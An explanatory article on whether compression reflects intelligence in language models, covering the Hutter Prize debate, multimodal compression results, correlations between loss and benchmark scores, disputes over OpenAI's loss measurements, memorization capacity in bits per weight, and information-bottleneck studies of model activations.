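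A network that learns from the file can compress it better than a pretrained one. Bellard's *ts_zip* uses a pretrained network of 169 million weights, about as many as tufazip's. It reduces enwik9 to 135.4 megabytes, not counting those weights, while tufazip needs 105.4 megabytes in total. The networks differ in design as well as training, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

Mahoney's *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* argues that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. At the time, no program had reached about one bit per character, Mahoney's figure for Shannon's estimate of the entropy of English. The leading programs are now below one bit per byte on enwik9, yet they can't hold a conversation. A low bit rate on this file is therefore weak evidence of the abilities people associate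 with chatbots. These results don't refute Mahoney's argument, because it concerns ideal compression and because the file's formatting code is probably easier to predict than prose.

### The case against counting size

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* that the rule against memorization now excludes the kind of AI that has made progress. Developers have improved language models by training larger networks on more text, and these networks take up more space than they can save by compressing one gigabyte. A model that is a terabyte larger than another and saves an extra 0.01 bits per byte would have to compress 800 terabytes of text to offset the extra size. By the prize's measure, Branwen writes, a model like GPT-5 is "stupider than a cat". Branwen adds that in 20 years the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI, apart from supplying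 researchers with two convenient test files.

Hutter's FAQ already addresses part of this objection by recommending either training the network during compression, as tufazip does, or using a larger body of text. With the first remedy, the weights no longer count toward the compressed size, but the network has little to learn from except one gigabyte, whereas large language models learn from many terabytes. With the second, compressing a terabyte at tufazip's speed would take about 19 years.

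Branwen would instead let contestants train models of any size on the current Wikipedia, then score the models on later edits, which nobody can have memorized. Each contestant would also receive the reigning champion's predictions and earn credit only for the bits saved beyond them. This would measure how well large models predict new text, but the score would no longer be a description length. A terabyte of stored facts and a short program would score the same if they predicted the edits equally well, so the contest would lose its connection to the theories of Solomonoff and Rissanen, which favour the shorter program.

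### Language models as compressors of text, images and sound

Delétang and colleagues measured compression both with and without counting the model's size. They assembled a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text (enwik9), photographs and recorded speech. They cut each dataset into pieces of 2,048 bytes, and the language models compressed each piece without access to the others. Each piece of a photograph was a patch of 32 by 64 greyscale pixels, at one byte per pixel. The models' weights stayed fixed during compression.

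The abstract states that Chinchilla 70B compressed the image patches to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%. PNG, a standard lossless image format, managed 58.5%, and FLAC, its counterpart for sound, managed 30.3%. The detailed results give somewhat weaker figures for the same model, 48.0% and 21.0%, which still beat both formats:

| Compressor | Text (%) | Images (%) | Speech (%) | Text, counting the weights (%) |
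|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 (used by 7-Zip) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights, trained on enwik8 | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

With the weights counted, Chinchilla's compression rates are 14,048% on images and 14,021% on speech. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, so someone who used it to compress one gigabyte would end up with about 140 times as much data.

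The compression rate without the weights measures how well a trained model predicts data, but it leaves out the space that memorized text takes up in the weights. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so its 8.3% on enwik9 may partly reflect stored articles. The rate with the weights includes that space and measures whether the model shortens the total description, but it depends on how much data is compressed. Chinchilla's text output is smaller than LZMA2's by 14.7% of the original size, so the savings would offset the size of the weights after about 950 gigabytes of similar text. A large model's weights are small compared with its training text, about 1.4% of the text's size for Llama 3.1 405B.

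Delétang and colleagues also trained small Transformers of different sizes on enwik8. For each amount of data there was a best model size, beyond which storing the extra weights took more space than they saved in compressing the data. The best size grew with the amount of data.

Later work has reduced both problems. Tsai (2026) compressed enwik9 to about 18% with the size of the language model counted and no additional training. This beats gzip and LZMA2 but is well behind the Hutter Prize record of 11%. Tacconelli (2026), in *Nacrith*, combined a language model of 135 million weights with small predictors that learn during compression. The system compressed enwik8 to 0.94 bits per byte, not counting the model, which at 16 bits per weight would be larger than the file. On a document published after the language model's training data ended, it reached 0.72 bits per byte. Greene also found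 low rates on news articles from 2026, which the models couldn't have stored. These results show that good compression doesn't require memorizing the text, but they can't show how much memorization contributed to the scores on Wikipedia.

### What compressing images shows

A language model can process photographs only as a string of characters. The researchers halved each pixel's value so that it matched one of the 128 basic text characters, which gave the model a long string of apparently meaningless characters to predict. They stored the leftover bit from each value separately, and these bits alone account for 12.5 percentage points of the image and speech compression rates.

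A rate of 48% means 3.84 bits per pixel, equivalent to choosing among about 14 equally likely shades instead of 256. PNG's rate corresponds to about 26 shades. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so a predictor can save many bits by assigning higher probability to characters close to recent ones. Compression rates generally improved as a model saw more of a piece, even though its weights didn't change, which suggests that it was learning the statistics of the data from its context.

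The result is evidence that a language model can do more than reproduce a blurred version of its training text. Chinchilla trained on web pages, books and code, and Delétang and colleagues consider it possible but unlikely that some of the images or recordings were there in text form. If they weren't, the savings must come from a more general ability to find and continue patterns. Training on text doesn't guarantee this ability. The small Transformer trained only on Wikipedia more than doubled the size of the images, because it assigned high probability to characters that didn't come next. The Chinchilla model with 1 billion weights compressed the images to 62.2% of their original size, which was worse than PNG, and the model with 70 billion weights compressed them to 48.0%.

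The experiment doesn't show that Chinchilla learned from text what the world looks like. A small grey patch rarely contains a whole object, and a program can predict its pixels well without identifying anything in it. Given the left half of each row of a photograph, Chinchilla generated right halves that were less noisy than gzip's but still incoherent. Beating PNG also doesn't make a language model the best available image compressor, since even LZMA2, which isn't designed for images, slightly outperformed PNG on these patches.

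## Comparisons of loss and ability across models

Programs such as tufazip compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia very well but can't hold a conversation. Large language models offer a better test of the link between compression and intelligence, because they can also answer exam questions and write software. Researchers can measure how well each model predicts new text and how well it performs such tasks, then check whether the models that predict better also perform better.

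### A straight line through 31 models

Early comparisons mostly stayed within one series of models, which shared a design, a tokenizer and training data. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* was the first broad test across developers. The researchers took 31 public base models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others, and used average benchmark scores as a stand-in for intelligence. They matched each group of benchmarks with text of a similar kind:

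| Ability | Text to compress | Characters (millions) | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | 131 | 5 |
| Coding | GitHub code, mainly in Python | 98 | 3 |
| Mathematical reasoning | Mathematics papers | 101 | 4 |

All the text dated from June to October 2023, the latest available, so the models were unlikely to have trained on it. The researchers measured bits per character so that they could compare models with different tokenizers. They gave every model the same 1,900 tokens of context, because a longer context makes text easier to predict but would not help with short benchmark questions.

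In each of the three areas, the correlation between bits per character and average score was about −0.95. A correlation of −1 would mean that every model lay exactly on a downward-sloping straight line. At −0.95, a line accounts for about 90% of the variation in scores (0.95 squared). Most individual benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

The correlation between loss and ability is an empirical finding about language models. It doesn't follow from the proof that prediction and compression are equivalent, because a model could save many bits by predicting punctuation and stock phrases better without solving any more problems. The correlation therefore partly answers the complaint that "compression" is just another name for the training objective.

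But some of the benchmarks are close to that objective. In HellaSwag, for example, a model must choose which of four endings best continues a passage, and researchers usually take a base model's answer to be the ending to which it assigns the highest probability. A better predictor of text has an obvious advantage on such a test. Scores on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, are stronger evidence.

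The researchers also left out poorly trained models, whose scores are noisy. Du (2024) found that on some tasks, models do no better than random guessing until their loss falls below a threshold, which was the same for all of those tasks. A straight line can't describe the relationship between loss and score on such a task over the full range of losses. The 31 models ranged from about 1 billion to over 70 billion weights, so a strong correlation among them doesn't mean that you can use a small difference in loss to predict which of two similar models will score higher.

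### A curve for code

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, found no clear relationship between bits per character and scores for newer coding models on the same three benchmarks. They suspected that the benchmarks were partly responsible, since these mostly test completion of short pieces of Python. Base models also often answer in the wrong format, and some developers had mixed instruction examples into pretraining, which inflates scores.

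The researchers put together a wider set of tests in several programming languages, which involved repairing code, explaining it and working out what it does. To teach each model the answer format without adding knowledge, they then trained it a little further on up to 4,995 examples from sources that its pretraining had probably included. StarCoder2-3B gave 136 empty answers on one benchmark before this training and one afterwards.

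With these changes, bits per character correlated strongly (−0.956) with the logarithm of the score, rather than the score itself. In such a relationship, each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor instead of adding the same number of points. For example, if saving 0.05 bits per character raises a model's score from 20% to 30%, saving another 0.05 would raise it to 45%, whereas a straight line would give 40%. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier line was a short stretch of this curve, which would look nearly straight.

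The association between loss and ability is more certain than its exact shape. The researchers chose the logarithm after comparing how well both versions fit, and their curve must eventually bend because no score can exceed 100%. The extra training matters more for interpreting loss, because it suggests that loss is a better guide to what a base model could do with a little preparation than to how it performs when first tested.

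### OpenAI's loss measurements

In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, arguing that progress in training better compressors is key to understanding advances in AI. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of its training data. Weights & Biases, which makes machine learning tools, attributes this choice to the weakness of public benchmarks. Models trained on internet data have often seen the questions or close variants, so a higher score may reflect memorization.

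overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

These figures are in nats per token. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 is equivalent to a fall from 1.43 to 1.10 bits per token, so if both models split the code into the same tokens, the later one would compress it into a file 23% smaller. That percentage doesn't show that the second model can do research mathematics and the first can't. In response to the chart, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 is a prediction, but "transformative" is too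 vague to test precisely.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 published losses for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to loss against release date, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Under the usual scaling laws, each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in computing power than the last, so steady growth in computing power would slow the fall in loss.

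*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong user gw, offers a less dramatic explanation, which is that the steep second line shows OpenAI catching up with methods and computing power it had accumulated. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and around March 2026 it released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The second line also covers only about nine months, so it can't establish a lasting trend.

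The period before 2026, when loss was nearly flat, is more informative about how loss relates to ability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The post concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

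### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki with the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives Kaplan's figures for loss and for an index of capability called AECI:

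| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

(Each company measures loss on its own code, so the Claude losses aren't comparable with OpenAI's.)

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 scores lower than o3 despite having a lower loss. But GPT-4.5 also has a lower loss than GPT-4o, and it scores 10 points higher than that model. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, so loss may still track ability among models with similar post-training.

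Pachocki also remarks that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, doesn't reduce the loss. Reasoning greatly improves results on hard problems, so it increases ability without improving compression.

Even if reasoning did help with prediction, it could have a tiny effect on the average loss. Suppose a program file has 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss on it is 0.9 nats per token, or 900 nats in total. One token is a number that takes a long calculation to find. If reasoning raises the model's probability for that number from 0.01 to 0.99, it saves 4.6 nats, and the average loss falls from 0.900 to 0.895. That change would be easy to miss, even though the model would be much more useful to someone who needs the number.

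A model can be capable without having a low loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a capable model that gives zero probability to the letter Z, so its loss on any text containing a Z would be infinite. Post-training also raises loss on arbitrary text, though by much less. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* covers mainly base models because a model trained on questions and answers no longer predicts such text well. When people compare a reasoning model's loss with its test scores, they are comparing the base model's loss with the finished model's scores.

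Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast ability rises when loss stays the same. The data cover 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, which developers released between January 2025 and July 2026 and which range from 8 billion to 1 trillion weights. Ivanov fitted a formula of the form

score = *a* − *b* × (base model's loss) + *c* × (release date)

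The score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and the loss is independent of the tokenizer. The fitted value of *c* was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Of two models whose base models have the same loss, the one released a year later should therefore score about seven points higher. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so ability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as theirs (95% interval 35% to 75%).

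Falling loss did not necessarily cause the other 48%. The frontier figure covers only the best models, while the 6.9 points come from all 19, so the two rates can't be used to divide progress into exact shares. The release date is also a proxy for everything else that changed over those 18 months, including better reinforcement learning and any training that developers aimed at the benchmarks. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to closed models such as OpenAI's.

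The formula, which uses both loss and release date, accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. The straight line through the 31 older base models accounted for about the same share using loss alone. Loss may have been enough there because those models came from a period of roughly a year, before developers did much reinforcement learning on reasoning.

### Tokenizers and the choice of text

OpenAI reports loss per token, so a change of tokenizer can distort the comparison. The company moved from the cl100k tokenizer to o200k with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the published losses may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has about twice as many tokens, so it tends to cut the same text into fewer, longer pieces, which are harder to predict. If it produced 5% fewer tokens from OpenAI's code, a loss of 0.904 per new token would equal about 0.86 per old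 one. Some of the apparent standstill after GPT-4 would then be an artifact of the tokenizer change. The gap in ability between GPT-4o and o3 would remain, because those models use the same tokenizer.

A second objection, from the philosopher Toby Ord, is that recent models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their general ability improves. Raschka similarly expects some future gains in pretraining to come from working out how much code to include.

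Loss on one kind of text may not carry over to others, so Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of 546 domains of English and code, from Reddit forums to individual programming languages. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, rejected loss on a fixed text for comparing models trained on different datasets. They used ten benchmarks instead, although these gave noisier results.

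Ivanov tested the objection by measuring loss on three mixtures of text: web pages, code and miscellaneous material. Each mixture came from three datasets, and all the text was newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and the choice of mixture made little difference to the 52% figure. Losses on individual datasets correlated less strongly. Measuring loss on code is therefore probably not a serious problem for broad comparisons, provided the sample is varied. OpenAI's sample comes from one company's code, and according to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small. Ord has also suggested that the shape of the loss curve is an artifact of the measurement, which is doubtful but possible according to the blog.

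Even with ideal test text, it is hard to tell how much a model has improved from a given fall in loss, because the entropy of the text, which is the floor on loss, is unknown. Larsen and colleagues list this "unknown floor" among the difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. If a model's loss on OpenAI's code falls from 0.91 to 0.76 nats per token, it has removed about half of its avoidable loss if the entropy of the code is 0.6, but only about a quarter if the entropy is 0.3.

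### Scale as a common cause

Larger models with more training usually have both a lower loss and higher scores. Scale could therefore produce the correlation between them even if better compression didn't improve ability. Data quality is another possible common cause. Patel and Han trained models using each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025, and found that better data had made training 12 times as compute-efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. They measured efficiency by benchmark scores, so these gains in ability don't depend on any particular measure of loss.

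Ivanov's regression can't separate loss from scale, because its formula doesn't include the number of weights. One way to separate them is to compare models of different sizes that have the same loss. If scale helps in some way that loss doesn't capture, the larger models should do better.

In tests on 12 datasets, Du et al. found that pretraining loss predicted a model's performance regardless of its size or the amount of data it had trained on. Measurements on the open LLaMA and Pythia models supported this. The results suggest that loss is a better summary of what a model has learned than size is. They don't prove that lower loss causes ability, since both could follow from the same underlying learning.

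In contrast, "Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream" found that larger models did better on later tasks than smaller ones with the same loss. The researchers used simplified datasets on which they could train models to the lowest possible loss. Changing the training algorithm also changed the results on later tasks without changing the loss.

The two sets of results are compatible if loss is a good guide to ability while models still have much to learn from their text, but a poor one once they reach the minimum loss. At the minimum, all models predict the training distribution equally well, so differences in ability must come from how they make those predictions. Large models trained on natural text are probably still above their minimum, which makes Du's result more relevant to them. But the simplified experiments show that loss doesn't fully determine ability.

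Among the models with equal loss, flatness did predict success. A model is flat if small changes to its weights hardly raise the loss. The weights of a flatter model can be rounded more coarsely without spoiling its predictions, so they take fewer bits to write down. Two models with the same loss give the data codes of the same length, but the flatter one may have the shorter total description, which is the quantity that Rissanen's principle minimizes. Compression could then account for a difference that loss doesn't reflect, as long as the description length includes the model. However, flatness is an imperfect measure of how many bits the weights need, because in many networks rescaling the weights can change the flatness without changing any prediction.

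## Training experiments on storage capacity

Flatness gives only an indirect estimate of how many bits a network's weights hold. Researchers can measure this more directly by training a network on data they generate themselves, because they know exactly how much information the data contains.

### Random strings

Random data suit this purpose because they contain no patterns, so a network can predict them only by storing them. Suppose a program writes strings of tokens by picking each one at random from a vocabulary of 1,024. A model that has never seen the strings needs at least 10 bits per token on average. If a trained model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2, its surprisal is 1 bit, a saving of 9 bits. No rule of grammar or fact about the world could have supplied those 9 bits, so they must be in the weights. The total stored is the sum, over all tokens in the data, of

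log₂ *V* + log₂ *p*

where *V* is the size of the vocabulary and *p* is the probability the model gives the correct token.

The experimenter then trains fresh copies of the same network on larger and larger random datasets. At first the total amount stored grows with the dataset, because the network can store all of it. Eventually the total levels off, and that plateau is the network's capacity.

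In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) used random data in this way and estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, or weight. A model with a million weights could therefore store about 450 kilobytes of random data. At 16 bits per weight, its file would take up 2 megabytes, so the recoverable data would amount to less than a quarter of the file's size.

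### What happens when real text fills the memory

A model can assign low surprisal to ordinary text without having stored that particular text. If a web page reads "Call Sarah on 555-0142", any good model of English will predict a phone number after "on", but only a model that has stored the page will predict those digits. Morris and colleagues therefore separate generalization, the information a model contains about the process that generates the text, from "unintended memorization", the information it contains about one particular dataset.

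The experiments used hundreds of models, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion weights, trained on datasets of increasing size. The models memorized until their capacity was full. When the datasets grew beyond that capacity, unintended memorization fell and the models began to generalize. We would expect this if patterns and individual passages compete for the same weights, since a pattern that recurs in thousands of documents reduces the loss more than one stored passage does.

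But a network can generalize before it fills its storage capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes the change that Morris and colleagues observed as "grokking", in which a network fits its training examples early and only much later gets new examples right. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) tested whether capacity determines when grokking happens. They trained small networks on division modulo a prime number, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. For the prime 113, they used 6,328 training problems. Storing the answers as if they were random would take about 43,000 bits, which would require about 55,000 weights at the capacity they measured for their networks.

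For several primes, the smallest networks that could solve new problems had slightly fewer weights than they would have needed to store a table of answers, so they had learned something more compact. Somewhat larger networks could have stored the whole table but also generalized without delay. Only even larger networks memorized the answers first and learned the rule later.

Song and Ye explain this by how long memorization takes. According to the formula they fitted, a network needs about 3,100 passes to memorize a random dataset that would fill half of the network's capacity, but only about 37 for one that would fill a tenth. A small network can therefore learn the rule before it finishes memorizing, even if it has enough capacity to store all the answers. Modular division is far simpler than language, so this doesn't show that language models behave the same way, but it does mean that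 a network can generalize for reasons other than running out of capacity.

### Facts about invented people

Most people care less about random strings than about facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a network can store by inventing people and writing biographies of them. For each person, a program picked every attribute at random from a fixed list:

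| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Major | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |
| Total | | 47.6 |

(The biographies also gave a city of work, but this adds no information because the employer determines it.)

The model also has to learn the names, which the program drew from 160 million possibilities. For a million people, the names add about 7 bits per person, and the full dataset contains about 55 million bits of knowledge, however many words the biographies use. The program could phrase each fact in 50 ways, but Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the surprisal of the names and attributes, because a phrase such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members" contains no information about a particular person.

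Researchers trained networks of 1 million to 500 million weights, mostly of the GPT-2 type, until each fact had appeared 1,000 times. Peak storage was between 2 and 2.3 bits per weight. Networks with at least one weight for every 1.8 bits in the dataset learned nearly all of it, so about 30 million weights are enough to store the facts about a million people. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the peak fell to about 1 bit per weight.

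The 2-bit figure held for several network designs, including some without the layers that researchers usually think store facts. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained networks with 16-bit weights and then rounded the weights to 8 bits, which had almost no effect on what the networks stored. Rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity to about 0.7 bits per weight.

A model can store a fact without being able to use it. To check for this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained the networks further on questions and answers about half of the people, then asked about the other half. The networks could answer from nearly everything they had stored. When each person had just one biography in a fixed wording, the networks stored almost as many bits, but the same researchers had found in earlier work that such networks could answer almost no questions from what they stored. Measuring capacity alone would hardly distinguish the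 two cases.

The biographies also test whether facts compete for space. In one experiment, seven-eighths of the training text described 100 million other invented people, while the facts of interest still came up 100 times each. The network then stored up to 20 times less about the people of interest. The extra text seems to have slowed learning rather than used up space. The network learned almost nothing about the 100 million people, who each came up less than once on average, and the loss shrank to a factor of 1.3 when the facts of interest came up 1,000 times each. Putting a special token at the start of each biography of interest reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one, without adding any storage. The result therefore doesn't confirm that facts compete for space, even though recall got worse, as it would if they did.

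### Why the estimates differ

The figures of 3.6 and 2 bits are compatible because they measure different things. Every token of a random string counts toward the total, whereas a network trained on biographies must also learn the sentences around the facts and how to find each value from a person's name, neither of which is counted. When Allen-Zhu and Li had another language model write more varied and realistic biographies, the measured capacity of their larger networks dropped slightly. They attribute the drop to irrelevant details added by the writing model.

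Insufficient training can also lower an estimate, as the drop at 100 repetitions shows. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, tried to rule this out by training for up to 40,000 repetitions and searching extensively for the best training settings. Their facts were random triples of the form (Paris, capital of, France), with a separate token for each entity and relation. On their six largest datasets, the smallest networks that learned every fact stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight. Even with much longer training, the figure for facts stayed well below 3.6 bits per weight.

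Basareh and colleagues emphasize the more surprising result that the width of the smallest sufficient network grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They suggest that language models could hold substantially more knowledge than earlier estimates imply. But the result leaves out the table that holds a row of weights for each token. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts of about 14 bits each, or about 700,000 bits in total, and the network had only 4,617 weights outside the table. To store all the facts, each of those weights would have to hold about 150 bits, far more than the 16 or 32 bits a computer normally uses for a weight. The table contained 99% of the network's weights, and including them brings the figure back to about 2.2 bits per weight.

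Capacity can also differ from 3.6 bits per weight on random data. Song and Ye adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to networks that learned one random answer per problem, and measured only 0.785 bits per weight. The experiments used different networks, data and training, so they can't show how much each difference matters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* takes a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight from the two main studies, which is a reasonable rough guide for ordinary language models.

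### Comparing a model with its training text

These figures allow a better comparison between a model and its training text than the model's file size does. Mistral Large 4, one of the largest recent models that anyone can download, has 1 trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. Qwen3-14B needed about 2.4 bits per token to compress recent news. At that rate, 450 gigabytes would hold the exact wording of 1.5 trillion tokens if the model used its weights for nothing else. Llama 3.1 405B, which has less than half as many weights, was trained on ten times that much text.

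For some models, both the number of weights and the amount of training text are public. *Think Twice* (2026) describes Metis-1.6 Logos, a model that a single researcher built with about a twelfth of the training data that is typical of comparable models. At the other extreme is SmolLM2 1.7B, a small model that its developers trained on 11 trillion tokens. The last two columns show how much each model could store for every 1,000 tokens of training text, roughly the length of a long web page:

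| Model | Weights (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Bits per 1,000 tokens, at 3.6 bits per weight | At 2 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metis-1.6 Logos | 10.2 | 1.02 | 36 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 15 | 97 | 54 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 1.7 | 11 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

(Logos is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. All of them count here because Allen-Zhu and Li found that such models lose only about a quarter of their capacity per weight.)

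At 2.4 bits per token, the exact wording of a 1,000-token web page takes about 2,400 bits, and Llama could store at most 4% of that. At 2 bits per weight, Llama has room for the details of about one of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people per page. SmolLM2 has room for less than one bit per page.

These are averages, and a model doesn't have to divide its capacity evenly. Web text is also repetitive, so a model has less to store than the token count suggests. But models reach the 2-bit figure only after seeing each fact about 1,000 times, and much of the web's content appears far less often. The estimates also come from models with at most 1.5 billion weights, and nobody knows whether they hold for a model with a trillion.

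A model might be able to store most of the facts in its training text, though not the exact wording. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. That would mean these texts contain less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, which is a guess rather than a measurement. Lu and colleagues (2024) are much less optimistic, estimating that memorizing Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion weights. Basareh and colleagues point out that this estimate relies on only 50 to 200 repetitions of each fact, although recall kept improving up to 1,000.

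### The information bottleneck

Capacity experiments measure what the weights store about the training data. In "Learning Is Forgetting", Conklin and colleagues instead measured activations, the temporary numbers a network computes as it reads a text. A network's activations can lose most of the wording of a question even when its weights store a training document word for word.

The study uses a theory called the information bottleneck, which describes how to shorten an input while keeping what matters for a prediction. Call the input *X*, the network's internal state *Z* and the text that follows *Y*. The mutual information *I*(*X*;*Z*) is the number of bits that the state reveals about the input, and *I*(*Y*;*Z*) is the number it reveals about what follows. An ideal state minimizes

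*I*(*X*;*Z*) − β *I*(*Y*;*Z*)

where β sets how much a bit of prediction is worth compared with a bit of storage.

For example, a language might have four equally common words, "cat", "dog", "runs" and "sleeps", in which either verb is equally likely to follow a noun and either noun is equally likely to follow a verb. A state that records the exact word holds 2 bits about the input, while one that records only whether the word is a noun or a verb holds 1 bit. Both hold 1 bit about the next word, so the second state predicts it just as well without storing the exact input word.

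Conklin and colleagues call *I*(*Y*;*Z*) divided by *I*(*X*;*Z*) the state's "optimality", which is 0.5 for the first state and 1 for the second. The ratio can't exceed 1, because the state is computed from the input and so can't contain more information about what follows than about the input.

In a real model, the state at each layer is a list of thousands of numbers, so its information content is hard to calculate. Conklin and colleagues picked 100 random directions and recorded how closely each state pointed toward each one. If the states for one token cluster in a few directions while the states for all tokens are widely spread, the state carries a lot of information about which token the model has just read.

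The states of OLMo2 7B first gained information, then began to lose some of what they held about the input as the loss started to level off. The 32-billion-weight version followed the same path, but the 1-billion-weight version completed only the first phase and then drifted slowly away from the ideal. SmolLM2 1.7B also failed to approach it. Pythia 1.4B, a model of similar size, compressed its input better, and it had trained on only about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the small OLMo2. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain number of weights to compress data of a given complexity. This would fit the capacity experiments, but the models also differ in their data and training methods, so the comparison is weak evidence.

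### Earlier disputes over the two phases

Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 that deep networks first fit their data and then compress it, and that the second phase makes them generalize. Two years later, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in small networks trained on a simple classification task. Other researchers soon found that the compression phase could depend on the network's activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input. Some functions map all large values close to 1 or −1. As the weights grow during training, different inputs produce nearly the same value, and a method that sorts values into bins registers this as lost information.

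*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reviews the dispute over whether training includes a compression phase. Experiments in 2018 found no such phase in networks using ReLU, a common activation function that doesn't squeeze large values. A 2019 study did find one with ReLU, in a task where part of the input was irrelevant, and a 2023 study found both the fitting and compression phases in a larger image-recognition network. Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) separately objected that networks can generalize without compressing.

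Each layer of a Transformer adds its result to the existing state instead of replacing it, so information about the input can easily survive to the final layer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that this design tends to inhibit compression, and that even the late layers of language models contain very rich information.

The OLMo2 results answer one of these objections, since they show a similar pattern in large models trained on real text. It is still unclear whether the states have lost information or the method has stopped detecting it. The method uses only the direction of a state, not its length, and 100 directions can't capture every difference between lists of thousands of numbers. The two phases also appeared with 50 directions and with two other collections of text, so they don't depend on using 100 directions or the original collection.

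The word "optimal" also needs some caution, because the true limit for a given body of text may be below a ratio of 1. A model may have to keep several bits about the input to gain one bit about what follows. Conklin and colleagues could calculate that limit only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens. For larger ones, they assumed that a model could achieve a ratio of 1 until the state held everything that could help the prediction.

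### Optimality and benchmark scores

Across 47 open models from six families, optimality, or the efficiency of a model's states, had a correlation of 0.52 with the average score on six benchmarks. Models that kept less information about individual input tokens tended to score higher (−0.38), while the amount of information about what follows was not significantly correlated with scores (0.08). Optimality therefore predicted scores better than either quantity alone. Its correlation with scores is much weaker than the correlation of about −0.95 between bits per character and scores across 31 base models.

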